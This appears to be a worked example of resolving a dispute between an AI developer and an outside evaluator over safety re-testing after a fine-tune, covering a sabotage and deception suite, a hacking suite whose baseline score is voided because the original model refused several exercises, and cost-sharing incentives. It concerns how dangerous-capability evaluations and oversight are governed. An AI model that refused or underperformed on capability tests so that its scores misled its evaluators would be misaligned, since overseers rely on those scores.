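The expert starts with the change plan, which requires running the sabotage and deception suite after any fine-tune of this kind, so the developer was wrong to call the screening sufficient. The plan lets the results of the other two suites carry over if the automated hacking score doesn't rise, and it didn't. But the baseline transcripts show that the original model refused several of the hacking exercises, so the old score is unreliable and the expert orders a repeat of the hacking suite. The original model didn't refuse any of the long autonomous tasks, so the old result for that suite stands.

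The evaluator receives $80,000 from the neutral account and the developer gets $40,000 back. The parties split the expert's $6,000 fee in proportion to how much of the claim each lost, so the developer pays $4,000 and the evaluator $2,000.

A cost award of this size does little to discourage weak arguments. Suppose the expert must accept or reject the whole $120,000 request, and the loser pays the $6,000. A developer that thinks only about money gains by refusing whenever its chance of winning exceeds

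$6,000 / ($120,000 + $6,000) ≈ 5%

An evaluator that makes a 20% profit on tests would earn $24,000 from the extra work if its request succeeded and lose $6,000 if it failed. It therefore gains on average by asking whenever its chance of success exceeds $6,000 / ($24,000 + $6,000), or 20%.

The default rule has a stronger effect on the developer. If the dispute delays the release by two days and each day costs $10,000, refusing is worthwhile only if the developer's chance of winning exceeds $26,000 / $126,000, or about 21%. The threshold would still be 5% if the developer could release immediately with a notice. Raising the evaluator's share of the costs would discourage doubtful requests, but also reasonable ones made with incomplete information. Letting the expert charge the whole fee to a developer that withheld the relevant log entries would be better.

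Either party has 30 days to take the decision to arbitration. A 45-day arbitration would end after about six more model refreshes, so the arbitrators could order one company to repay the other but couldn't usefully reconsider the release.
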